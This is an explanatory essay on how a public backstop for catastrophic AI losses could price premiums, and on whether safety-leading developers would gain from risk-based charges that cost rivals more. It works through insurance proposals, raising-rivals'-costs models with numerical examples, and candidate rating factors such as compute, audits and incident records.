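# Would safety-leading AI developers support risk-based backstop premiums that cost their rivals more?

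## Public cover for extreme AI losses and the ways to price it

A backstop is public cover for catastrophic losses beyond what private insurance or the company responsible can pay. It can take the form of insurance, reinsurance (insurance for insurers) or an indemnity (a promise to meet someone else's liabilities). The United States has had a backstop for nuclear accidents since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and one for terrorism since 2002. It has none for artificial intelligence, though lawyers, insurers and a Washington think tank have drawn up several proposals.

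A government that set up a public backstop would have to decide what each AI developer pays. It could charge them all the same, or charge more to those more likely to cause a disaster. Because developers compete, the decision would shift costs between rivals. A company that expected a good safety rating would have a self-interested reason to lobby for risk-based premiums, since it would pay less and its competitors would pay more. How strong that incentive is depends a good deal on how the scheme works.

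### Why private insurers stop short

Insurers pool losses that happen independently. A fire in one warehouse does not make a fire in the next city more likely, so an insurer with thousands of policies can predict its yearly claims and hold enough capital to pay them. AI losses can happen together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by 37 authors from insurers, universities and AI companies, puts the share of deployments that depend on three model providers at over 80 percent. A defect in one widely used model could therefore bring claims from thousands of unrelated businesses at once. One defect can also cause many losses within a single firm. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a miscalibrated vision system on a production line, which leads to thousands of identical claims where there would otherwise have been one bad unit.

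In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) applies a nine-point test that insurers have used for more than four decades to decide whether they can cover a new risk. Generative AI fails three points outright. The largest possible loss is too big, the record of past losses is too thin to estimate their frequency, and insurers cannot see which models a customer runs or whether its safeguards exist. CSIS treats the third failure as the most basic. An insurer that cannot tell careful customers from careless ones tends to attract the careless (adverse selection), and customers it cannot check have less reason to take care once they have cover (moral hazard).

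Specialist AI policies stop at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly cannot get more than about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its own balance sheet. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points to Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage. OpenAI's reported cover would pay for about a quarter of one percent of that. Lawyers call a company in this position "judgment-proof" because it could not pay damages above a certain sum, even if a court ordered it to. Victims bear the rest, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the company no reason to prevent losses beyond what it could pay.

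Some specialists think the worry is overdone. According to CSIS, the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will develop, as one did for cyberattacks. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October 2026 that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Both points are good evidence about everyday losses but weak evidence about catastrophes, because one would expect few claims before the first catastrophe happens. Trout and colleagues think the ordinary market can achieve cover in the billions by 2030, but they still assign disasters such as engineered pandemics or the collapse of critical infrastructure to separate institutions, including government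 backstops.

### Flat premiums, risk-based premiums and the exposure base

The premium is whatever a developer pays for backstop cover, even where a proposal calls it a fee, an assessment or a contribution. To work it out, the government needs an exposure base, which is the quantity it charges on: the computing power used in training, say, or revenue, or the amount of use a model gets. In the simplest form,

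premium = rate × exposure.

Under a flat premium, two developers with the same exposure pay the same amount, however carefully each works. A risk-based premium rises with the loss a developer is expected to cause, so their rates must differ if their expected losses do.

As an invented example, suppose that two developers each train one model of the same size per year. One has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing a $20 billion loss to the backstop, and the other has a 3-in-1,000 chance. Their expected yearly losses are $20 million and $60 million. A flat premium that covers both would be $40 million each, while risk-based premiums would equal each developer's expected loss. Under the flat premium, half of what the safer developer pays is a cross-subsidy that covers the other developer's risk.

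The base on which a premium is charged can blur this distinction. Under a single rate per unit of compute, developers pay the same for two equally large models but more for a larger one, and larger models may well be more dangerous. Such a premium tracks risk only to the extent that size does, and it ignores everything a developer does to make a model of a given size safer. A useful test of any proposal is whether two developers with equal exposure but different safety practices would pay different amounts.

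Three kinds of developer have different stakes in the answer. A safety-leading developer is one at the frontier whose safety practices are stronger than its competitors' on stated measures. Deciding which companies meet that description requires evidence, for Anthropic as much as for any other. An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so other people can run and alter copies it does not control. A late entrant reaches the frontier after its rivals have built up revenue, compliance staff and a track record. The groups overlap, since a late entrant may also publish its weights, and an open-weight developer could in principle lead on some measures of safety.

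### Who pays, and on what, under each proposal

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) makes the most explicit case for a risk-based premium. Trout's program would be compulsory for any developer training a model above a threshold of "effective compute", the number of arithmetic operations in training multiplied by a factor for algorithmic efficiency. The developer would pay a premium for every training run, and in return the government would indemnify it directly. Trout prefers this to reinsurance because, without insurers in between, the premium directly affects the developer creating the risk. A government agency would estimate the damage in each disaster scenario, an expert survey would supply the probabilities, and the premium scale would stay fixed until the next survey, perhaps a year later. Part of the revenue would go back to the industry as matching funds for safety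 research.

The case for risk-based premiums starts from a complaint about the indemnity fees for nuclear plants. The government set each plant's fee by multiplying its maximum power output by fixed multipliers, so an operator could reduce the fee only by designing a smaller plant. Trout's program is open to the same complaint, because Trout recommends making the premium a function of effective compute, and the sample survey question asks how likely a disaster is from an AI "trained on compute x". If compute is the only input, two developers with equally large models pay the same, whatever their safeguards. But Trout also mentions "individualized" fees, and expects developers to lower their fees by reducing the risks that the survey names. A safety-leading developer would get a discount for its practices only if somebody rated each developer separately.

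Trout concedes that the government could not pay in an existential catastrophe either. For those risks the cover is nominal and the premium is a tax on danger, which Trout is content to call it.

Friedman's proposal uses no public money. If a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for it, all the other frontier developers pay the excess, each in proportion to its riskiness. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty funds, through which insurance companies cover the obligations of an insolvent member. Strictly, this makes it a risk-differentiated obligation (a duty or charge that weighs more on riskier developers) and not a backstop. Developers owe nothing until a disaster happens. In the simplest version, they owe nothing until the company responsible has exhausted its own funds, which preserves that company's incentive to take care. Friedman allows for an earlier trigger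 where it would be better to keep the company in business, for instance because it is close to a safety breakthrough.

Friedman suggests measuring riskiness with a formula based on inputs such as compute, parameter count and revenue from AI products, all of which measure size. A successful developer with excellent safeguards could easily owe more than a careless newcomer, which is close to the opposite of what a safety-leading company would want. Friedman cites the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, whose formulas for charging US banks combine financial and risk measures, and an AI formula could likewise include safety practices. The proposal also allows developers to insure one another against the new liability, with contributions scaled to risk and better cover for members that adopt more safeguards.

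The other designs stack private, industry and public money in layers. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) proposes that frontier developers be required to buy private liability insurance, that an industry-run pool absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and that federally backed reinsurance cover the extreme losses. Private insurers would price the bottom layer and could charge riskier developers more, to the extent that they can identify them. In the top layer, the exposure base and the link between premiums and risk would depend on how Congress priced the reinsurance. Premiums could be finely graded by risk for the first few hundred million dollars of loss but flat or zero above that, where the largest losses fall.

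Another way to fill the middle is a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recommends that the government require a handful of frontier developers to insure against specific catastrophic risks and encourage them to form a mutual, as nuclear operators eventually did. As a fallback, the government would force commercial insurers to offer the cover together through a joint underwriting association. The proposal rules out "pure captives", insurers owned by the single company they cover, because the largest developers would use them to self-insure. Trout and colleagues list both a developers' mutual and a government backstop among their institutions for catastrophic risk. Two months later, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) argued in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* for a mutual that would enforce standards, review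 members' incidents and pool safety research. All three have worked at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, so they are not disinterested.

Members of a mutual pay for each other's losses, so each has a reason to want the others charged in full for their risk. The members, who are competitors, also own the body that sets the charges. Trout and colleagues advise insurers of AI agents to use evaluation scores, system specifications and safeguards as pricing inputs. A developers' mutual could do the same, and developers with equal exposure but unequal care would then pay different premiums.

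CSIS published its own layered design in September 2026, modeled on Price-Anderson. Private cover would take the first losses. The whole industry would fund the next layer through retrospective assessments, which are charges that companies pay after a loss, and the federal government would stand behind both. CSIS borrows the layer sizes from a sketch in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which has roughly $500 million of private cover followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions. CSIS prefers this design to the terrorism program because it says that program works in practice as a subsidy. It also wants Congress to define in advance what counts as a catastrophic AI event, and to prepare the backstop without rushing to authorize it. CSIS says an incident database and a national map of uninsurable losses should come first.

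The CSIS recommendation contains no formula for dividing the industry layer among developers, which is what rivals would fight over. To set a flat premium, the government needs only an estimate of the total expected loss, but for a risk-based one it also needs to know each company's share of that loss. Hardly anyone has the loss data for either.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

No AI backstop has become law. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) rates a backstop modeled on the federal terrorism insurance program as the option with the most capacity for extreme losses but the least near-term political support, because no mass AI loss has yet pushed lawmakers to act. Congress created the terrorism program after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Price-Anderson Act is a more encouraging precedent because Congress passed it when private insurers declined to cover commercial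 nuclear power on their own.

Insurers are limiting their coverage of AI risks. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80 percent of insurers' requests. But Jergler (2026) reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that how widely insurers actually use the exclusions would stay unknown until policies came up for renewal. These clauses mostly affect businesses that use AI, not the few developers who would pay for a backstop, but they add to the pressure for a public response.

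The Trump administration's answer so far has been to keep AI labs legally liable. On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that AI labs were asking for a liability exemption and that Congress should not give them "a blank check on liability" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Six days later he told CNBC that the government could not absolve the labs and take over the responsibility itself (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a narrower request for a waiver covering certain kinds of safety conversations while the industry works toward voluntary standards.

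Bessent was speaking about waivers, and a backstop with a premium is not a waiver, since developers pay for it and, in the layered designs, remain liable for the first losses. Still, an opponent could describe any federal layer as the government taking responsibility, and under the terrorism program the Treasury secretary certifies which events qualify. At the same hearing, Bessent also warned against "regulatory capture" by the large labs, a charge that would quickly come up if those labs asked for premiums that cost their rivals more.

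For now, liability law is an uncertain basis for this cover. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough and that there is no settled rule on whether the developer or the user is responsible for what an AI agent does. Cover for developers' liabilities is worth little if courts rarely hold developers liable. The administration has also softened its position slightly. On November 12, officials from its AI task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months so that companies would report serious incidents (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). That request concerns action by regulators, and Bessent's stance on waivers has not changed.

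Nobody has yet asked a developer to vote on a premium schedule, so forecasts of which companies would back a risk-based one have to rely on economic theory and on what firms, including AI developers, have done when they faced comparable choices.

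## How risk-based premiums change a safer developer's profit

Risk-based premiums could raise a safer developer's profit in two ways. Its own premium would fall, because it would stop paying for other developers' risk. Its competitors' premiums would rise, which might let it charge more or take customers from them. A developer that considers only its own costs may do best under a heavily subsidized flat premium, but one that also considers its competitors' costs may want no subsidy.

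### The developer's own bill

Suppose developers A, B and C impose expected yearly losses of $100 million, $200 million and $300 million on a backstop. A flat premium that covers the full cost would be $200 million each, so A would subsidize C by $100 million. Risk-based premiums would cut A's bill to $100 million, raise C's to $300 million and leave B's at $200 million.

The total is $600 million either way, so C loses what A gains. Based on this arithmetic alone, C would spend as much to stop the change as A would to get it.

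A public subsidy alters the choice. If taxpayers bear 75 percent of the expected cost, the flat premium falls to $50 million each and A's risk-based premium to $25 million. Risk-based pricing now saves A only $25 million. A also pays less under the subsidized flat premium ($50 million) than under a risk-based premium with no subsidy ($100 million). On its own bill, A prefers the subsidized flat premium to the unsubsidized risk-based one whenever the subsidy is larger than

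1 − (A's expected loss ÷ average expected loss),

which is one half here. The safer A is, the larger that subsidy has to be. If A's expected loss were $20 million and the average stayed at $200 million, it would have to exceed 90 percent.

Congress would probably settle the subsidy and the premium formula in the same negotiation. If legislators offered A a cheap flat premium, A might well take it and stop asking for risk ratings.

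These figures leave out what the cover is worth to the developer. That value is the same under either kind of premium, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. But a judgment-proof company, one without the assets to pay the damages it could owe, has little reason to buy cover voluntarily, so it may not want a backstop at all.

### A market leader and its smaller rivals

The analysis so far treats the premium as a fixed cost that reduces profit. A premium that grows with output also raises a competitor's cost of serving each additional customer, which can change the market price.

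In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out when a firm profits from raising its competitors' costs. They compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals leave the market and hopes to recover the money later. A firm whose rivals' costs have risen can increase its price or market share immediately, without driving them out or having larger financial reserves than they do. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard that costs the large firm almost nothing but excludes its competitors. Another is an industry-wide wage contract in coal mining that raised costs more for small, labor-intensive producers than for large, mechanized ones.

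In the model, one large firm (the leader) sets the price, and the others form a competitive fringe. Each fringe firm is too small to affect the price, so it produces until its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, equals the price. The leader's residual demand is the quantity customers want at a given price minus what the fringe supplies. When a rule raises the fringe's marginal cost, the fringe supplies less at every price, so the leader can charge more for the quantity it already sells.

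The rule usually raises the leader's costs as well. The leader's profit is its output times the gap between price and average cost. It therefore gains if the price it can get for its present output rises by more than its average cost. Salop and Scheffman express this as a condition on how unevenly the burden falls:

(rise in leader's average cost) ÷ (rise in fringe's marginal cost) < 1 ÷ (1 + e/((1−s)E)).

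Here e is the elasticity of market demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. E is the elasticity of the fringe's supply, and s is the leader's market share.

If customers buy the same amount whatever the price (e = 0), the right-hand side is 1, and the leader gains from any rule that costs it less than it costs the fringe. If demand is perfectly elastic, the right-hand side is 0, because the price cannot rise. A large E helps the leader, since the fringe cuts its output sharply when its costs rise. A large market share for the leader makes the condition harder to meet, because there is less rival output to cut.

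A numerical version shows the size of these effects. Let customers buy 120 − p units at price p. The fringe supplies p − 20 − f, where f is the premium it pays per unit, and the leader's cost per unit is 20 + g, where g is its own premium. The leader's residual demand is then

(120 − p) − (p − 20 − f) = 140 + f − 2p,

and its profit is (p − 20 − g)(140 + f − 2p). The price that maximizes this is 45 + f/4 + g/2, which gives a profit of

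2(25 + f/4 − g/2)².

Each dollar added to the leader's own premium lowers its profit twice as much as a dollar added to the fringe's premium raises it. The leader therefore earns more than it would with no premium only if its own premium is less than half the fringe's.

| Premium per unit (fringe / leader) | Price | Leader's output | Fringe's output | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45 | 50 | 25 | 1,250 |
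| 8 / 2 | 48 | 52 | 20 | 1,352 |
| 6 / 4 | 48.50 | 49 | 22.5 | about 1,200 |
| 5 / 5 | 48.75 | 47.5 | 23.75 | about 1,128 |

With a large safety advantage (8 against 2), the safer developer prefers a risk-based premium to no premium. With a modest one (6 against 4), it prefers no premium, but if the government is going to impose one anyway, it prefers a risk-based premium to a flat one. The same company could therefore oppose a backstop one year and campaign for risk-based premiums the next, without any change in its interests.

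More than half of the leader's gain from risk-based premiums comes from raising its rivals' premium. Charging the fringe 8 per unit and the leader 2 raises 264 in revenue. A flat premium of about 3.65 per unit would raise the same revenue but leave the leader with a profit of about 1,160, which is about 192 less than it earns under the risk-based premiums. Cutting the leader's own premium to 2 accounts for about 81 of that difference, and raising the fringe's to 8 accounts for the other 111.

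The fringe's profit falls from 312.5 with no premium to 200 under the 8/2 premiums. This 112.5 loss is slightly larger than the leader's gain of 102, and the difference matters in models where firms bid for and against a rule. Customers also lose, because the price rises from 45 to 48.

### Whose costs set the price

Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, applied the idea to government rules. They began with a market in which every firm takes the price as given. A group of firms gains from a rule if it raises the price by more than it raises the group's average cost. But the price moves with the costs of the marginal producers, who only just break even.

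Suppose the price is 40, one rival makes its product for 10 a unit, and another makes it for 40. A premium of 5 on the high-cost rival raises the price to 45, provided customers still need its output. The same premium on the low-cost rival leaves the price at 40, so that rival pays the premium and nobody else in the market gains.

Risk-based premiums fall on the developers most likely to cause a disaster, who may not have thin margins. If the riskiest developer is also rich and efficient, charging it more does little to help the others in this kind of market. A potential entrant is different because it compares the market price with its full average cost before deciding whether to enter, so Salop and colleagues count all of its costs as marginal.

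They also found that every firm in a competitive market can gain from a rule that raises marginal costs by more than average costs, because the rule restricts output as a cartel would. A group of firms can even profit from a rule that raises only its own costs, but a dominant firm cannot, since it already limits its output as much as it wants to. In principle, then, developers with no safety advantage could support a premium whose rate rose steeply with output.

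The standard Cournot model of a few large competitors, in which each firm chooses its output given what the others produce, fits AI better than a model with one dominant firm or hundreds of tiny ones. Suppose A, B and C make up the whole market, with the same demand as before (120 − p) and the same unit cost of 20. Their full-cost premiums are 2, 4 and 6 per unit, in proportion to their expected losses of 100, 200 and 300.

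| Scheme | Premium per unit (A / B / C) | A's profit | B's profit | C's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No premium | none | 625 | 625 | 625 |
| Flat, full cost | 4 / 4 / 4 | 576 | 576 | 576 |
| Risk-based, full cost | 2 / 4 / 6 | 676 | 576 | 484 |
| Flat, 75% subsidy | 1 / 1 / 1 | 613 | 613 | 613 |
| Risk-based, 75% subsidy | 0.5 / 1 / 1.5 | 638 | 613 | 588 |

A now does best under the unsubsidized risk-based premium, even though it pays twice as much per unit as under the subsidized flat premium, because the subsidy helps A's competitors more than it helps A. This reverses the ranking based only on what A pays, so a forecast of A's lobbying depends on whether the premium grows with output.

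Switching from flat to risk-based premiums raises A's profit by 100, lowers C's by 92 and leaves B's unchanged. Compared with no premium, A gains only because three times its own premium is 6, which is less than its rivals' combined premiums of 10. If B were nearly as safe as A, and the premiums for A, B and C were 2, 2 and 3, A would earn slightly less than with no premium.

### Premiums owed once

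A lump-sum premium, by contrast, doesn't change prices or output. The government charges a developer a fixed amount each year, or for each training run, regardless of how many customers it serves, so the cost of serving one more customer stays the same. Each developer's profit falls by the amount of its premium, and A again only has to compare bills.

That changes if the premium makes a rival leave the market or stay out of it. In the example with a leader and a fringe, suppose a third of the fringe's supply disappears. The remaining fringe supplies two-thirds of p − 20, the leader raises its price from 45 to 50, and its profit before the premium increases from 1,250 to 1,500. The leader would be willing to pay any lump-sum premium below 250 to bring this about.

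A safer developer would gain from a premium that drove out a rival, even if it paid as much as everyone else. Suppose it leads a market with three smaller, equal rivals, each earning about 104. If every firm must pay a lump sum of 120, the three rivals can't all stay profitably. Once one leaves, the other two earn 150 each before the premium, which is enough to cover it, and the leader makes 1,380 after paying its own 120. If the lump sum is 90, no rival leaves, and the leader's profit falls from about 1,250 to 1,160.

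Hviid and Olczak (2015) showed in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that this holds in most standard models of competition among a few firms. In the Cournot market above, each firm earns 400 before fixed costs if there are four firms, 625 if there are three and about 1,111 if there are two. If fixed costs are 450, three firms operate and each makes 175. If one of them gets everyone's fixed costs raised to 625, a rival leaves and the remaining two make about 486 each. The strategy is profitable because the fewer firms there are, the more the others gain when one leaves. It can be profitable even when the firm's own fixed costs rise by more than its rivals' do, whereas raising costs that vary with output is rarely profitable in that situation.

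With identical firms, it isn't obvious which of them should leave. Hviid and Olczak argue that rivals expect the lobbying firm to stay, because a firm that meant to leave would not have lobbied to raise its own costs. This seems a fair assumption about a profitable incumbent facing a start-up, but it is weaker for two giants with equally patient investors.

A lump sum can therefore exclude rivals without being risk-based. A flat charge on every frontier training run would exclude them, and the leader would not need a good safety rating to benefit. Trout's program charges for each training run, so it is closer to a lump sum than to a per-unit charge. Because the charge depends on compute, it might also push a rival toward smaller models. That would lower the quality of the rival's product rather than raise its cost of serving customers, an effect these economic models leave out.

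The effect of a premium also depends on the developer's size. Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $47 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). A $300 million premium is about 0.6 percent of that and would not drive the company out of the market. The same premium would take 60 percent of the revenue of a newcomer with $500 million.

### How well AI markets fit the model

The per-unit argument is also weaker because the premium is small relative to revenue. In the worked example, the fringe paid 8 on a product that had sold for 45, or about 18 percent of the price. If rivals instead paid 0.6 percent of the price and the leader 0.2 percent, the leader's profit would rise by about 0.2 percent compared with no premium. A developer would be unlikely to lobby for that gain alone. If the government charged for existential risks, as Trout proposes, premiums might be much larger, and the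 incentive would grow with them.

Demand for AI is probably inelastic enough for developers to pass some of the cost on to customers. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used data from Microsoft's cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies buy access to many models. Among companies hosting the same open-weight model, they found that a 1 percent higher price went with about 1.1 percent less usage. They expect the elasticity of the whole market to be well below 1.1, because customers can switch between two hosts of one model more easily than they can give up AI. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter usage, also found demand inelastic overall, though usage by hobbyists and for automated development work shifts quickly to cheaper models.

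Nobody seems to have measured the other quantities in Salop and Scheffman's condition, so this example uses invented values of one-third for the leader's market share and 3 for the fringe's supply elasticity. The leader then gains if its costs rise by less than about 65 percent of the rise in its rivals' costs when the elasticity of demand, e, is 1.1, and by less than 80 percent when e is 0.5. A developer with half its rivals' expected loss per unit would gain in both cases. But the relevant e is for the products that carry the premium, and demand for those is much more elastic than demand for AI as a whole if customers can switch to rivals not subject to the premium.

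Market concentration has fallen too far for a single leader to set prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracks the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. In three years the index fell from 4,558 to 2,086, about the level five equal firms would produce. On OpenRouter, Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in 2025. The Cournot table is therefore a better guide than the dominant-firm example, and it still shows a gain for A. However, a lead that lasts only months is a weaker reason to seek a law that lasts for years, and the developer with the best safety rating may not have the most customers.

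The evidence is against these models' shared assumption that developers sell the same thing. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost as much usage as the new model gained, while OpenAI's and Google's models lost very little to it. Open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, yet for much of the year they handled under 30 percent of usage. Most companies that Demirer and colleagues observed on Microsoft's service concentrated over 90 percent of their usage in a single model. If a premium raised a rival's price by 1 percent, few of its customers would move, and some of those would go to a third developer. A small premium would also leave open-weight models far cheaper than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

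Recent price cuts are harder to reconcile with the model. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, notes that without the cut, Luna would have compared badly on cost with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Martindale (2026), in *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*, describes how by August falling prices and competing models were pushing AI companies to cut their own costs. In September OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other, according to Nolan (2026) in *What AI slowdown?*.

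In a price war, a developer that has to pay a higher premium may absorb it to keep its customers. Prices then don't rise, and the safer developer benefits only if its rival eventually weakens. That benefit would be slow and uncertain, the same problems that make predatory pricing unattractive. The Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* interprets developers' simple per-token prices as a sign that they are putting growth ahead of short-term profit. A developer with that priority would probably use the savings from a lower premium to cut its prices. The pressure to keep prices low may be easing, since both companies plan to go public and need to show investors a sustainable business, as Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) points out.

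Falling costs matter mainly because their effect on the premium depends on whether it is charged per token or on revenue. Du found that prices halve about every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. A premium fixed in dollars per token that began at 2 percent of the price would rise to about 13 percent after three years at the economy rate. A premium set as a percentage of revenue would stay at 2 percent. The decline doesn't cancel a cost advantage, because all developers' costs are falling, but a 5 percent advantage is only about as large as one month's drop in an economy model's price.

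Flagship models are a partial exception. Du found no clear downward trend in their prices, partly because models that reason at length before answering cost far more. *State of AI* reports that businesses keep paying high prices for critical tasks. If safer developers gain much from their rivals' premiums, it will probably be by selling the most capable models to large businesses, where demand is least sensitive to price and fewer rivals can do the work.

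### Objections to the theory

The economist Donald Boudreaux, an early critic of the theory, argued in *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock* (1990) that it neglects how rivals respond. He considered a firm that buys up a scarce input, such as all the juiciest oranges, to keep it from other juice makers. The suppliers would tell the other juice makers, who would join the bidding, and no firm would end up with an advantage.

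Supporters had three replies. First, customers would gain from helping the rivals outbid the monopolist, but each would leave others to pay. Second, the monopolist could pay suppliers not to produce. Third, even a bidding war that nobody won would raise the cost of the final product. Boudreaux answered that the first reply assumes a monopoly already exists, when the theory is supposed to explain how one arises. Before a monopoly exists, rivals can compete for the supply contracts on equal terms.

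This objection is weaker for a premium set by law. No supplier can offer a developer a better rate, and the premium lasts until Congress or an agency changes it. Rivals can still respond, but only through politics.

The theory's founders raised some of the other doubts themselves. Salop and Scheffman showed in *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986) that a profitable cost-raising strategy can lower the market price, raise rivals' profits, or leave society better off. The price can fall if the rule makes rivals' supply much more responsive to price, because the leader then has less room to charge more. Society can gain if output moves from high-cost rivals to a low-cost leader. A developer could therefore profit from risk-based premiums without the premiums being harmful. Whether they correct a market failure has to be judged separately, and Salop and colleagues said in 1984 that the two explanations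 for a regulation, private profit and market failure, are often both true.

*20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, by Scheffman and Higgins, reviews how the idea held up. Scheffman had started on it as an FTC economist working on a case against the big oil companies, which the FTC claimed were overbuying crude oil to squeeze independent gasoline sellers. The documents showed that the companies worried about the independents and thought about how to shut them out. But the sales data showed the independents growing, largely because the big companies were selling them surplus fuel. Scheffman's lesson was to check the basic facts before building a theory on them. Likewise, an AI developer's internal enthusiasm for burdening competitors would not show that a premium actually did so.

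Scheffman and Higgins conceded that the theory of raising rivals' costs cannot separate harmful conduct from ordinary competition, which also injures rivals. They cited the judge Frank Easterbrook's advice to "leave raising rivals' costs to the academy". They found most attempts to identify the strategy in old antitrust cases unconvincing, though they accepted one detailed study of Standard Oil. The only category for which they found credible evidence of a significant problem was firms using government or legal processes to exclude competitors. A campaign for risk-based premiums would fall into that category. Scheffman was defending his own work, but he conceded so much of the original theory that the part he kept deserves some weight.

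Rivals can also respond by becoming safer, which a risk-based premium is designed to encourage. In the leader-and-fringe example, the leader earns 1,352 when it pays 2 and the fringe pays 8. If the fringe improves until it also pays 2, the leader's profit falls to about 1,200, less than the 1,250 it would have earned with no premium.

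## How a developer comes to be rated as safer

A developer gains from risk-based premiums only if the rating favors it, and that depends on what the government decides to measure. The loss a developer should expect to cause has two parts:

expected loss = exposure × risk rate,

where the risk rate is the expected loss per unit of exposure. Writers on accident law make a similar distinction between how much someone drives and how cautiously they drive each mile. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that insurers often find the caution harder to assess than the mileage.

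### Lower risk per unit, higher premium in total

Suppose a careful developer has a risk rate of 1 and usage of 10, while a careless one has a risk rate of 3 and usage of 1. If premiums equal expected losses, the careful developer pays 10 and the careless one pays 3. The careful developer pays over three times as much in total but only a third as much per unit of usage.

The careful developer's support for those premiums would depend on the alternative. If the government would otherwise split the total of 13 equally, the careful developer would pay 6.5, so risk-based pricing costs it 3.5 more. If the alternative is a flat rate on usage, each unit costs about 1.18 and it would owe 11.8. Risk-based pricing then saves it 1.8, or 15 percent, and makes the careless developer's bill two and a half times as large.

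The saving is small because the careful developer accounts for 10 of the 11 units, which keeps the flat rate close to its own risk rate. If the usage figures were reversed, the flat rate would be about 2.82, and risk-based pricing would cut the careful developer's bill by 65 percent. A rating therefore reduces a careful developer's own bill by a larger percentage when it has a small market share than when it dominates the market.

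### What the rating could measure

Seven measures are plausible candidates. Compute, revenue and usage mainly describe size, and the other four are attempts to capture danger or care.

| Rating factor | Who would score well | How a developer could game it | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Efficient developers and makers of small models | Train on another model's outputs, or move computation from training to use | A leader with efficient methods |
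| Revenue | Start-ups and developers that give models away | Bundle AI with other products and book the income there | Developers with many users but few sales |
| Usage | Developers with few customers, or whose users run their own copies | Distribute through channels that nobody counts | Open-weight developers |
| Measured capability | Developers behind the frontier | Test with little effort or computing power | Followers |
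| Audit results | Developers with safety staff and good records | Choose the auditor and limit what it sees | Developers that already work with auditors |
| Incident record | Developers with few users, or with poor monitoring | Search less and report less | Developers that rarely look |
| Published safety framework | Large companies with policy staff | Write vague thresholds and revise them later | Companies that already have one |

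A formula that used revenue both to measure exposure and to set the risk rate would charge a large developer twice for being large.

Premiums based on training compute could favor a safety leader that trains its models efficiently, though compute looks like a more neutral measure. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading frontier models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. If a rival's model did take 10²⁷ and premiums were charged per operation, the rival would owe at least ten times as much as Anthropic would for one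 of those Claude models. A program that applied only above 10²⁶ would exempt those Claude models.

The disclosure covers most but not all Claude models. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about the figures, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more. Those are probably the models that matter most for a backstop.

Trout's program would charge for effective compute, which adjusts for algorithmic efficiency. In principle, this removes the advantage that an efficient developer would have if premiums were based on raw compute. Suppose a leader uses 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations with an efficiency factor of 5, and a rival uses 2 × 10²⁶ with a factor of 2. Under a charge on raw compute, the leader would pay 40 percent of the rival's premium. Effective compute is 4 × 10²⁶ for both, so they would pay the same. But the agency would need to know each developer's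 efficiency, which is among the developer's most valuable secrets. If the agency applied one industry-wide factor instead, the leader would again pay less than the rival.

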